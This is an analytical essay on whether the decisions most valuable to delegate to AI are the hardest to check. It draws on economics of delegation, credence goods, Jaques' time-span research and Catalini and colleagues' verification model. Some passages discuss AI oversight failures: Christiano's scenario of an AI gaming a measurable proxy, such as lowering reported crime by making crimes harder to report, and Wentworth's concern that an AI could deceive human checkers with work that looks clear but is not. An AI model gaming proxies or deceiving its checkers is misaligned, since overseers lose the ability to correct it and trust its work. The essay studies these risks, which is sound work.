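# Are the Most Valuable Decisions to Delegate to AI Also the Hardest to Verify?

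## What it means to delegate a decision and to check it

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's choice take effect without a person making the choice again. Software developers already delegate many small choices this way. A common proposal is to start with decisions that people can easily check and leave the rest until the AI has earned trust. Some critics object that AI will be worth most in strategic, scientific and policy judgments, whose results are the hardest to check, so delegating the checkable decisions first would capture little of the value and teach people little about the decisions that matter. Others reply that much of the greatest value is in decisions people can check, that most of the value lies in routine work, or that forecasts about the near future can be used to test judgment.

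The decisions that people might delegate to AI differ widely. The maintainer of an open-source program decides whether to accept a patch, a proposed change to the code. A drug company decides which candidate molecule to take into human trials. A government decides which industries to favour for the next ten years.

A patch is usually small. The average human-written patch changed about 17 lines in the sample for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that measures AI abilities. Automated tests can check such a change quickly, and a maintainer who regrets accepting it can remove it.

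Choosing a drug candidate commits a company to far more. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Need for NAMs* that fewer than one in ten candidates that enter human trials win approval, and that a successful drug takes more than 13 years on average and costs up to 6 billion dollars. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing and have an interest in showing that present methods do badly. But a separate review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, gives a similar approval rate of about 10% and a similar time of 10 to 15 years, with a lower cost of upwards of 1 to 2 billion dollars.

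The industrial policy example comes from the UK, where the government published a ten-year strategy in June 2025. It favours eight sectors, including advanced manufacturing and financial services. Most of its targets are for 2035. For example, the government aims for annual business investment in advanced manufacturing to rise from £21 billion to £39 billion by then, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Technical Annex* (2025).

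### Delegation and advice

An AI that drafts a patch for a maintainer to judge is giving advice, because the maintainer still decides whether to use it. If the patch goes into the program without anyone making that decision, the maintainer has delegated it to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied both arrangements in an online fact-checking experiment, in which an AI could either decide a case itself or assist a person with its prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. People gave the predictions too little weight, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

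Advice can turn into delegation without anyone planning it. A draft essay, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, counts a decision as handed over when a person keeps the formal power to approve it but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. One of its examples is a programmer who presses a key to accept each suggestion unless it is obviously insane. Another is a child king whose word is law but whose vizier manages the kingdom, so anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. A workable test for delegation is therefore whether the person's approval ever changes the outcome. An approval that never does is hardly a separate decision, or a check on the AI's. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, holds that a reviewer must understand the work well enough to challenge it, and that a routine approval click has no value.

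Programmers today mostly delegate the details of execution to AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An AI classifier assigned each decision from the transcripts, so these shares are approximate. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users were still watching the work, and they interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

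### Stakes, reversibility and value

The stakes of a decision are how bad the consequences of a wrong choice would be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this criticality and treats it separately from reversibility, which is how far the effects can be undone. An agent can discard an email draft, for example, but it cannot undo sending the email. A drug company can stop a trial, but it cannot get back the years it spent on the wrong molecule. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, which suggests that most agents were doing modest work in early 2026.

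The delegation itself can also be easier or harder to reverse. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires that a team be able to give any task back to a person without friction or stigma. It argues that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep increasing how much they delegate.

The value of delegating a decision is how much better the result is when the AI decides than when the person does, including the time saved. This value can be small even when the stakes are enormous. If a company's scientists and an AI would pick the same molecule, delegating the choice saves little more than meeting time, even if billions of dollars depend on it. A software maintainer with hundreds of patches waiting may gain a good deal by delegating decisions that each matter very little. The value is also hard to measure, because only one of the two choices takes effect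 for any given decision.

### What makes a decision hard to check

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a decision was good, before or after it takes effect. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can do that. A decision can score badly on it for quite unrelated reasons, and an online essay, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, likens sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Four features are worth keeping apart:

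- Cost is the money and expert time that a check takes: running a patch's tests costs almost nothing, while a drug trial costs a great deal.
- Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its ground truth, the fact or outcome that settles whether it was right: a drug candidate chosen today may not reach approval for more than a decade.
- Noise is the tendency of a check to give wrong or inconsistent answers: when METR showed maintainers human-written patches that their projects had really accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.
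- Some decisions have no ground truth that anyone will ever observe: nobody will see how the UK would have fared with eight different sectors.

The patch is the easiest of the three decisions to check, but the result still depends on how it is checked. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks with automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were just badly written. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but it does show that a patch can pass automated tests and still fail a careful review. Tests can also reject good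 patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that some tests are too strict because their writers had one particular solution in mind.

Industrial policy combines nearly every difficulty of checking a decision. The Department for Business and Trade will track investment, productivity and exports but will not use them directly to evaluate the strategy, because it cannot clearly attribute changes in them to specific policies. It also expects lags between investment and growth. Even so, later research can partly check such a policy. South Korea promoted heavy and chemical industries from 1973 to 1979. About half a century after that decision, *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) used the start and end of the policies to estimate their effects, and found that the favoured industries expanded and became more competitive.

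### Results, reasoning and track records

A person can check a decision by looking at its result, the reasoning behind it, or the record of whoever made it.

The most direct way to check a decision is to look at its result, but one result may be weak evidence of whether the decision was good. When nine in ten drug candidates fail, most well-chosen candidates fail too. Some failures also leave open whether the drug worked. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect, but the rest include candidates that companies dropped for commercial or strategic reasons.

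The reasoning behind a decision is available long before its outcome. A colleague can read the case for a molecule before anyone takes it as a drug, and the UK government published its method for selecting industries ten years before the targets fall due. How much a reader can verify this way depends on the field. In mathematics, a valid proof is enough to establish the result, but an argument for favouring the life sciences may look sound and still rest on a wrong guess about the world economy, which rereading the argument won't reveal.

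A track record, meaning a series of past answers scored against what turned out to be true, lets people judge a decider without following its argument. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that a perfect test of the quality of research would make the researcher's reputation unnecessary. An unknown who makes a breakthrough in mathematics can show that it is right, but economists have found this much harder. Reputation helps when people can't check the work directly, but a track record takes many decisions to build. If one company's drug candidates won approval 15% of the time and everyone else's 10%, it would take about 300 of that company's candidates to distinguish it from the average by the usual statistical standards.

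### Strategic judgment

Eric Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, defines a strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices", as reported in *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025). This is more exact than the common use of "strategic" to mean little more than "important". It identifies a strategy by how it guides other decisions, whatever its content. On this account, a decision is strategic when people could not have guessed it in advance, when they can rely on it to stand, and when many other choices interact with it. Van den Steen (2013) points out in *A Formal Theory of Strategy* that "maximise shareholder value" fails as a strategy because everyone expected it anyway.

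In the version of the model behind the definition that Gans uses, a project consists of many decisions, and each can add to revenue in two ways. Decision *k* earns an amount α*ₖ* if the choice is right on its own, and a further amount γ*ₖₗ* for every other decision *l* that it fits. A choice with an α of 1 that interacts with a hundred others, at a γ of 0.1 each, can bring in 1 by being right and 10 by fitting. A few such choices can guide many others. In one of Van den Steen's examples, with 1,000 decisions that all interact equally, the strategist investigates six or seven at most. Irreversibility makes having a strategy more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make the irreversible decision itself more strategic.

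The UK's selection of eight sectors fits the definition well. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the strategy repeatedly commits the government to prioritising those sectors in research spending, skills, finance, infrastructure and regulation. Accepting a patch seldom guides other decisions. Choosing a drug candidate falls in between. For a large company it is one bet among dozens, but for a start-up with a single molecule it determines nearly every later choice. In *AI as strategist*, written for managers, Gans suggests that AI might manage a drug company's trial design while people decide which molecules to pursue.

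A strategic judgment is a choice of aims or direction that is made under uncertainty, shapes many later choices, and is seldom repeated. Because such choices are rare, a track record takes a long time to build. But the definition allows for results that are quick or easy to check, so whether valuable strategic judgments are hard to verify is an empirical question.

### Three versions of the claim

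People who say that the most valuable decisions are the hardest to verify may mean any of three things:

- (a) The general version: across all decisions, the more valuable a decision is to delegate, the harder it is to verify.
- (b) The remaining-work version: this relation holds among the decisions that people have not yet delegated, whatever is true of decisions as a whole.
- (c) The ordering version: because of (a) or (b), a checkable-first order fails. Such an order gives AI authority over easily verified decisions first and over others later, as it earns trust.

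The general version of the claim can be false even when the version about remaining work is true. For example, an imaginary drug company makes six kinds of decision, each with made-up scores out of ten.

| Decision | Verifiability | Value of delegating | Already delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much stock to hold | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Which software patches to accept | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Which applicants to interview | 5 | 2 | No |
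| Which supplier to use | 4 | 4 | No |
| Which candidate to take into trials | 3 | 7 | No |
| Which diseases to work on | 1 | 8 | No |

Across all six rows, more valuable decisions tend to be easier to verify, with a correlation of about +0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. Among the four kinds of decision that humans still make, the correlation is about −0.9, meaning the more valuable ones tend to be much harder to verify. A manager who looked only at those four would wrongly conclude that this pattern holds for the whole company.

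Delegating the most checkable decisions first can still work if either relation holds. The imaginary company has followed that order so far and has already captured 19 of the 40 points of value. Even if the general version were true, it would not show that this order fails, because it compares single decisions without accounting for how many there are of each kind. Suppose that delegating one patch decision is worth 1 and delegating the choice of which diseases to work on is worth 1,000. With 10,000 patches a year, the patches are worth ten times as much in total.

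The ordering version therefore needs further premises. The checkable decisions must have little total value, and success on them must be weak evidence of how the AI would handle the others. A different order must also work better, which is far from obvious if it means giving an AI with no track record decisions where mistakes would be serious and hard to undo.

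## The case that the most valuable judgments resist checking

The main argument for the claim is that people gain most from delegating a decision when the AI has knowledge they lack, and that lacking this knowledge also makes it hard for them to tell whether the AI decided well. Supporters add that the results of important decisions take longer to appear and that important goals are harder to measure.

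Versions of this claim are common in advice to managers. A 2026 article from Duke Corporate Education, which trains executives, predicts that automation will next spread to work such as claims processing, where someone can check the answer easily and reliably. For strategic judgments, such as whether to enter a new market, it says there is "no scalable check" until the outcome is known. One of its examples is economists' failure to foresee high US inflation after the pandemic. But events did settle that question, and in 2022 Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, admitted that she had been wrong about the risk. The example shows that forecasting is hard, which is weak evidence that the most valuable decisions are the hardest to check. Economists who study delegation have a better argument.

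### The information gap

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. In its model, a boss and an employee choose among projects that look identical to anyone who hasn't studied them. With probability *p*, the boss learns what each project would yield, and with probability *q*, the employee does. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to the boss. The employee's favourite is worth *cB* to the boss on average, where *c* is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. The boss picks their own favourite if they know what the projects would yield. Otherwise they approve whatever the employee proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse.

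The employee's knowledge helps the boss only when the boss is uninformed, so it is worth (1 − *p*)*qcB*. The right to overrule the employee matters only when both have studied the projects and want different ones, so it is worth *pq*(1 − *c*)*B*. Suppose *B* is 100, *q* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.8.

| Chance that the boss is informed | Value of the employee's knowledge | Value of the right to overrule |
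|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.6 | 17.1 |
| 10% | 68.4 | 1.9 |

An ignorant boss gains far more from the employee than an informed one does, but benefits far less from the right to overrule. These figures leave out the cost of studying the projects and treat *p* and *q* as fixed. In the full model, employees study the projects harder when the boss can't overrule them, an effect with no obvious counterpart in software.

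Aghion and Tirole observe that headquarters has traditionally kept decisions about long-term investment and the whole firm's strategy, while divisions decide on manufacturing and purchasing. They explain this by noting that a division manager's preferred choice may be bad for other divisions or for later managers. A boss can therefore have good reason to keep a valuable decision even when its results are easy to check.

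Congress faces a similar problem when it writes laws for the executive branch to carry out. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) examines major US policy initiatives from 1947 to 1992. It argues that Congress leaves more to the executive when legislators are less certain of a policy's effects, and when the two branches have similar goals. Legislators who trust an official's aims have less need to check the official's decisions. People who delegate to an AI would need a way to find out whether its aims match theirs.

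The gap also makes it less effective for a person to check an AI's decisions by redoing them. Suppose each decision has two options, the AI picks the right one 95% of the time, and the AI and the person make mistakes independently. In 10,000 decisions, the AI makes about 500 mistakes.

| | Person is right 90% of the time | Person is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from delegating | 5 points | 40 points |
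| Disagreements | 1,400 | 4,550 |
| AI mistakes that the person objects to | 450 | 275 |
| How often the AI is right when they disagree | 68% | 94% |

The more accurate person gains little by delegating, but an objection from that person lowers the chance that the AI is right from 95% to 68%. The less accurate person gains eight times as much, but an objection from that person lowers the chance only to 94%. In general, an objection multiplies the odds that the AI is right by (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the person's own accuracy. This factor is close to 1 for someone who does little better than a coin toss, so their objection barely changes the odds.

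Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help the weaker checker much. Even if the checker were right every time the AI was wrong, the AI would still be right in 90% of their disagreements. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the checker's objections are even less likely to be correct.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

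### When the result doesn't settle the question

Approving a decision and waiting for its consequences works only if the consequences show whether the decision was good. Economists sort goods by when buyers learn about their quality. In Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes in the shop, and learn about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

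Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who needed the operation. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the expert made a mistake either, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt later. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after the repair that they have paid for something they didn't need or didn't get.

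Some strategic decisions have the same problem. A company that reorganises on an AI's recommendation and then prospers doesn't learn whether it needed to reorganise. Its problem is harder to solve than the car owner's, because a credence good is hard to judge only for a buyer who lacks the right expertise. A second mechanic can inspect the old brake shoes, and a pathologist can examine the appendix. Consultants can study the company's accounts, but nobody can observe how it would have done without reorganising.

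### Delay and the level of a job

Important decisions may also be hard to check because their results arrive late. The psychoanalyst and management theorist Elliott Jaques tried to measure this delay at Glacier Metals, a British manufacturer where he began work in the late 1940s. He wanted to know why employees largely agreed on what each job should pay. According to strategy+business' *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, three shop stewards suggested that the answer was time, because factory operators had hourly wages, the ranks above them had weekly or monthly pay, and executives had annual salaries.

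Jaques called his measure the time-span of discretion. In its original form, published in 1956, it was the time that slightly substandard work could continue before the employee's manager would notice. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, illustrate it with a clerk whose manager wants at least 30 invoices checked a day. A clerk who checks only 28 or 29 will be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks, and the manager may need another week or two to be sure something is wrong. The job's time-span is therefore about four working weeks.

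Jaques asked employees in confidence what they should earn. Those whose jobs had the same time-span named similar amounts, whatever kind of work they did. He called this amount felt-fair pay. In the scale he eventually developed, it doubles at each level from the second up.

| Time-span | Example of a job | Felt-fair pay, as a multiple of the lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day to 3 months | Sales clerk | 1 |
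| 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager | 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 years | Head of a department | 3 |
| 2 to 5 years | Plant manager | 6 |
| 5 to 10 years | Head of a business unit | 12 |
| 10 to 20 years | Chief executive of a company with 20,000 people | 24 |
| 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of a typical Fortune 500 company | 48 |
| 50 to 100 years | Chief executive of General Electric | 96 |

Later researchers also found a close relationship. Gould's *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* (1985) studied 37 posts at four libraries and obtained time-spans for 33 of them. The time-spans ranged from two weeks to 18 months, and their correlation with felt-fair pay was 0.95. Gould put the figure in earlier studies at about 0.90. Carraher and Chait's *Level of work and felt fair pay* (1999) found that the amount of work, in Jaques's sense, predicted actual pay in two groups of public employees,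 152 people in all.

These results are weaker evidence about feedback delay than they look, because Jaques changed his definition in 1964. From then on, the time-span of a job was the planned length of the longest task a manager assigned to it. Gould used this version, so the correlation of 0.95 is between felt-fair pay and the planned length of the longest task. The two definitions are related, since nobody can fully judge a five-year project after a month. But people can often tell that a project is going badly long before its deadline.

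The procedure may also have inflated the correlation. Gould first asked employees what they should earn, then settled the time-spans with their managers, usually over several interviews. Already knowing the pay figures, Gould could have unintentionally steered those interviews.

Laner and colleagues tested the method in several factories around San Francisco. They also found that competent analysts got different time-spans for the same jobs, especially at the lower levels, where opinions about fair pay varied most. The measure is easy to get wrong because it depends on a single longest task. Jaques had credited a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, but Laner and colleagues found that running the plant itself involved no task longer than about a year and a half. The longer tasks were projects such as installing new equipment, which took up little of the manager's time, and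 an interviewer who missed them would understate the time-span by 70%. Laner and colleagues still considered the method valuable for comparing senior jobs, partly because it had no serious competitor.

The plant manager's case matters for delegation because people delegate decisions rather than whole jobs. A job with a five-year time-span can consist mostly of decisions whose results are known within weeks. Pay is also a poor guide to the value of delegating, since a well-paid manager may already decide as well as an AI would. Jaques's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people expect higher pay for jobs with longer assignments.

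### Goals that are hard to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that the difference between measurable and unmeasurable goals would grow as AI improved. Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error, which requires a score for each attempt. When the outcome people care about arrives late, or is costly or impossible to observe, developers have to score attempts on a proxy, a substitute they can measure now. For example, a police force can count reported crimes much more easily than all crimes. An AI rewarded for lowering the count might do so by making crimes harder to report.

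People can respond by improving the proxy or by forbidding particular abuses. Christiano expected these fixes to work for a while, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to correct. People would then have to find corrections by further trial and error, again guided by something easy to measure. He called the result a slow-rolling catastrophe, in which the pursuit of measurable goals would gradually replace human intentions in determining where society was heading.

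Christiano offered this as a realistic picture of how AI could go wrong, but it is a forecast without data to support it. Schools and companies have long pursued poor proxies for their goals, and they have sometimes noticed and changed course. His conclusion therefore depends on AI improving the pursuit of measurable goals much faster than it improves anything else.

If AI does widen the gap that much, it is harder to argue that strategic judgments would be the most valuable ones to delegate. An AI that outperforms people mainly at measurable goals would have the smallest advantage where goals are hard to measure, so delegating those decisions would gain little. The information-gap argument depends on AI being much better than people at judgments nobody can score, and Christiano gives a reason to doubt that trial and error would produce such an AI. Trial and error could still produce one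 if skills learned on measurable tasks carry over to the rest.

### Whether checking takes the same knowledge as deciding

The information-gap argument also assumes that a person who couldn't have made a decision well can't check it well. This is often false. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but almost anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do.

In the earlier example, the person checked the AI by making each decision again. Suppose instead that the person who is right only 55% of the time reads the AI's reasons and objects to 80% of its wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. Over 10,000 decisions, the person makes 400 correct objections and 475 mistaken ones, so the AI is right in only 54% of the cases where the person objects. These objections are more informative than those of the person who was right 90% of the time, yet delegating still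 raises accuracy by 40 percentage points.

Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the boss can verify it instantly and at no cost once the employee presents it, and soft if the boss can't. A machine-checked proof is an extreme case of hard information. In their model, when information is hard, even an ignorant boss can make some use of the right to say no, by refusing to approve any project until the employee shows that it isn't harmful.

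John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued online against Christiano about how often a good answer is easy to recognise. He started from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture gives no information about problems outside that class, though many people take it as a sign that checking is generally easier than finding.

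Wentworth's counterexample was writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do this, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops. Christiano replied that the example works only if the author may submit an obscure program, since a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. He thought people's intuitions came from ordinary experience anyway, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

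Wentworth worried that the author might try to deceive the checker by looking for a program that seems clear but isn't. In his view, reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano agreed that establishing whether an arbitrary piece of software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he thought that a reasonable chance of catching a problem was enough for delegation, and that people could use other AI systems to look for problems. A flaw in a program may be extremely hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. If the explanation is too difficult to follow, the person who found the flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the program.

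Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after it is pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was weak evidence against such flaws, because people would rarely notice when a correct explanation had failed to convince them. He suggested looking for examples among the entries to a contest for obscure code. He also took juries as a sign that such cases exist, since a lawyer can point out a real error in the other side's argument and still not persuade the jurors. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. He had looked at some results from a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time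 never shows that none are left.

Christiano has the stronger argument for software, because a successful attack settles whether a flaw exists. But his suggestion of sending back whatever is unclear would mean refusing the particle accelerator, and giving up exactly those decisions where the people checking can't follow the AI's reasons. A program that only has to stop is easy to rewrite more clearly, while a good corporate strategy may have no version that an outsider would find obvious.

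Parts of a strategy are still easy to check. The article from Duke Corporate Education divides the decision to enter a new market into parts such as tax structures and supply costs, which an AI can analyse well, and parts such as future changes in regulation, which have no right answer yet. If a second AI reviews the plan and objects that a tax exemption expired last year, the directors can look it up. But they can't look up an objection that regulators will turn hostile in six years, and judging it takes the same foresight as making the decision.

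## How prices and selection make the remaining valuable work harder to check

Valuable decisions can end up being the hard-to-check ones even if value and verifiability are inherently unrelated. Cheap AI lowers what people can earn from easily checked work, so the work that still pays well is mostly hard to check. People also tend to delegate valuable, checkable decisions first, which leaves the valuable decisions that are hard to check.

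*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the argument about prices. It models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, as a race between the cost of having a machine do a task and the cost of having a person check whether the machine did it well.

### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

In the model, the cost of automating a task is *H*/(*K*(*A* + *P*)). *H* is the difficulty of the task, or roughly how much someone would have to measure to get it right. *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *P* is the private data a company holds about its own work. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

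The cost of checking a decision is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the feedback delay and *S* is the expert's experience. A longer delay raises the cost even if the expert spends only an hour reading, because whoever approves a decision remains answerable for it until the results come in. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often foresee the outcome. If an expert costs $200,000 a year and has an *S* of 4, checking a decision costs about $1,000 when the result arrives in a week, $50,000 when it arrives in a year, and $500,000 when it arrives in ten years.

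A company automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if the check costs less than the verification budget, *B*, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two tests sort all work into four zones. This table uses the paper's names for the zones and made-up numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
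|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 | Runaway Risk Zone: 20 |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone: 10 | Pure Tacit Zone: 30 |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check, here 40%. The measurability gap is the share that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, here 60% − 50%, or 10 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues note that the gap is a net figure. In this example, AI can cheaply do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the gap is only 10 points because it subtracts the 10 tasks in the artisan zone, which people can afford to check but AI can't do cheaply.

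As computing power grows, every task eventually becomes cheap to automate. The safe zone and the risk zone then hold 50 tasks each, and the gap is 50 points. According to the paper, companies will use AI in the risk zone anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the damage.

It also predicts that checking will become more expensive. People learn to check work largely by doing the work themselves, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that beginners learn from. If *S* fell from 4 to 2, every check would cost twice as much, and a budget of $50,000 would cover delays of up to six months instead of a year. But the paper suggests that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much, that person's checks cost twice as much, and by the same formula a loss of experience would make checking cheaper.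 The paper doesn't estimate which effect is stronger.

### Price, marginal value and total value

Work in the safe zone should eventually sell for little more than the cost of the computing it uses. Any seller with a similar AI system can do it, and buyers who can check the result don't need to pay extra for a seller they trust. This assumes real competition. If a few companies controlled the best systems, they could keep prices well above cost.

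Buyers who can't check a result will pay for someone to guarantee it. Catalini and colleagues give the example of ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that launched an insured AI agent in February 2026, after simulated attacks had given insurers an idea of the risks. They expect income to move towards such guarantees and towards work that nobody can measure yet. Wu (2026) makes the complementary point about measurable work in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a Californian town hall: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized".

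In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini describes this as a change in the value of human work. Value here means what people can get paid for, which may be very different from how much good the work does. Suppose a company could use up to 1,000 small software fixes a year. The most useful one is worth $1,000 to the company, and each further fix is worth $1 less than the one before.

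| | People make the fixes | AI makes the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fix | $800 | $10 |
| Fixes the company buys | 200 | 990 |
| Total spending | $160,000 | $9,900 |
| Marginal value (value of the last fix) | about $800 | about $10 |
| Total value of the fixes | about $180,000 | about $500,000 |
| Company's gain after paying | about $20,000 | about $490,000 |

Spending falls by 94% while the total value nearly triples. If the company also pays a strategist $200,000 a year, it spends twenty times as much on strategy as on fixes, but that doesn't mean strategy benefits it more. The paper allows for this possibility. It calls the cheap, measurable part of the economy the source of abundance, and gives the example of a taxi ride whose price no longer includes a driver's wage. We can't tell from prices alone how AI's total value divides between routine tasks and strategic judgments.

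Marginal value is the better guide to what the company should delegate next. After 990 fixes, one more is worth only the $10 it costs, so any large further gain must come from other work. If AI has already made most checkable work abundant, that other work will mostly be hard to check. Falling prices therefore give some support to the claim that the remaining valuable work is harder to check, but not to the claim that valuable decisions in general are.

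Even this effect may not last, because high pay gives people a reason to find ways to check the work. Catalini says in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* that AI keeps turning text, images and behaviour into data that someone can grade, so a field that looks unmeasurable today may soon be measurable. The interview lists frontier research and politics among the fields that will remain hard to measure. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on how companies combine AI services, similarly expects the obstacle to weaken wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools.

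### A budget that rises with value

The model's equations use a single *B* for the whole economy rather than a separate value for each task, so whether people can afford a check depends only on the delay, the expert's wage and the expert's experience. Yet the paper defines *B* as the most anyone would pay for safety "or the economic value of the task", which would vary from task to task. If *B* is the task's value, a check that costs $50,000 is unaffordable for a $5,000 decision but a trivial expense for a $50 million one. Among decisions that cost the same to check, the more valuable ones would then be more verifiable, whereas critics of starting with checkable tasks claim the opposite.

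A sensible company would pay less than the decision's full value for a check, because a check is worth only the losses it prevents. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of decisions, a mistake costs the whole value of the decision, and a check catches half of the mistakes. A check is then worth 5% of the decision's value, or $250 for the $5,000 decision and $2.5 million for the $50 million one. The $50,000 check is worth buying for any decision worth more than $1 million.

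Longer delays don't necessarily change this. By the paper's formula, checking a decision with a ten-year delay costs $500,000, still far less than $2.5 million. If the budget is a fixed fraction of the value, more valuable decisions become less affordable to check only when the delay grows faster than the value. The large decision is worth 10,000 times as much as the small one, so if the small one's results arrive in a day, the large one's would have to take more than 27 years for it to be less affordable to check.

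The formula treats waiting as a monetary cost, but a company can't always pay to wait less. It can speed up some checks by hiring more reviewers or testing a product in several cities at once. But it can't find out this year whether the product will still sell in ten years, even if it pays an expert $500,000 to take responsibility. Catalini and colleagues say that some tasks are impossible to verify at any budget, but their formula doesn't give that result for any finite delay, because a large enough *B* always covers the cost. So a valuable decision can still be hard to check, but mainly because its ground truth arrives late or never, however much anyone spends.

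In a later section, the paper drops the fixed budget and lets companies choose *B*, and they spend more on checking when they would have to pay for failures. The paper predicts that they will hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, but still describes corporate strategy and macroeconomic policy as prohibitively expensive to audit. That follows from long delays if the budget is fixed. If the budget rises with value, boards and finance ministries can afford a great deal of checking, but they may learn too little from it before the results are in.

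In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who delegates a task pays for the AI, for checking its output, and for redoing the task if the check finds a mistake. The worker chooses how thoroughly to check, with no fixed limit, but a more thorough check costs more. Someone who would suffer from an undetected mistake has reason to check more carefully as the possible loss grows.

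Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked an AI's output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) recommends something similar for science, with scarce human checking going to research that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. Researchers' need for this advice suggests that higher-stakes work doesn't always get more checking.

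### Assumptions and evidence

Catalini and colleagues don't fit their equations to data. They assume the form of the checking cost, and they assume that an AI checking another AI would be bad at catching the mistakes they have in common. They also leave a full mathematical treatment of several extensions, including the one on prices and wages, to a later version.

In the newsletter *Import AI 447* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop", with economic theory included more for "the performance of theory" than to support the argument. He thought parts of it read like AI-generated text but admitted that there was no way to know. *Theory Slop*, a blog post by thinkingaides written with AI assistance, objects that doctors, lawyers and engineers already risk their licences if they sign off on unchecked work. The paper partly allows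 for this by predicting more checking where liability is high. Its treatment of *B* is a more serious weakness here, because whether valuable decisions are hard to check depends on which definition of *B* one uses.

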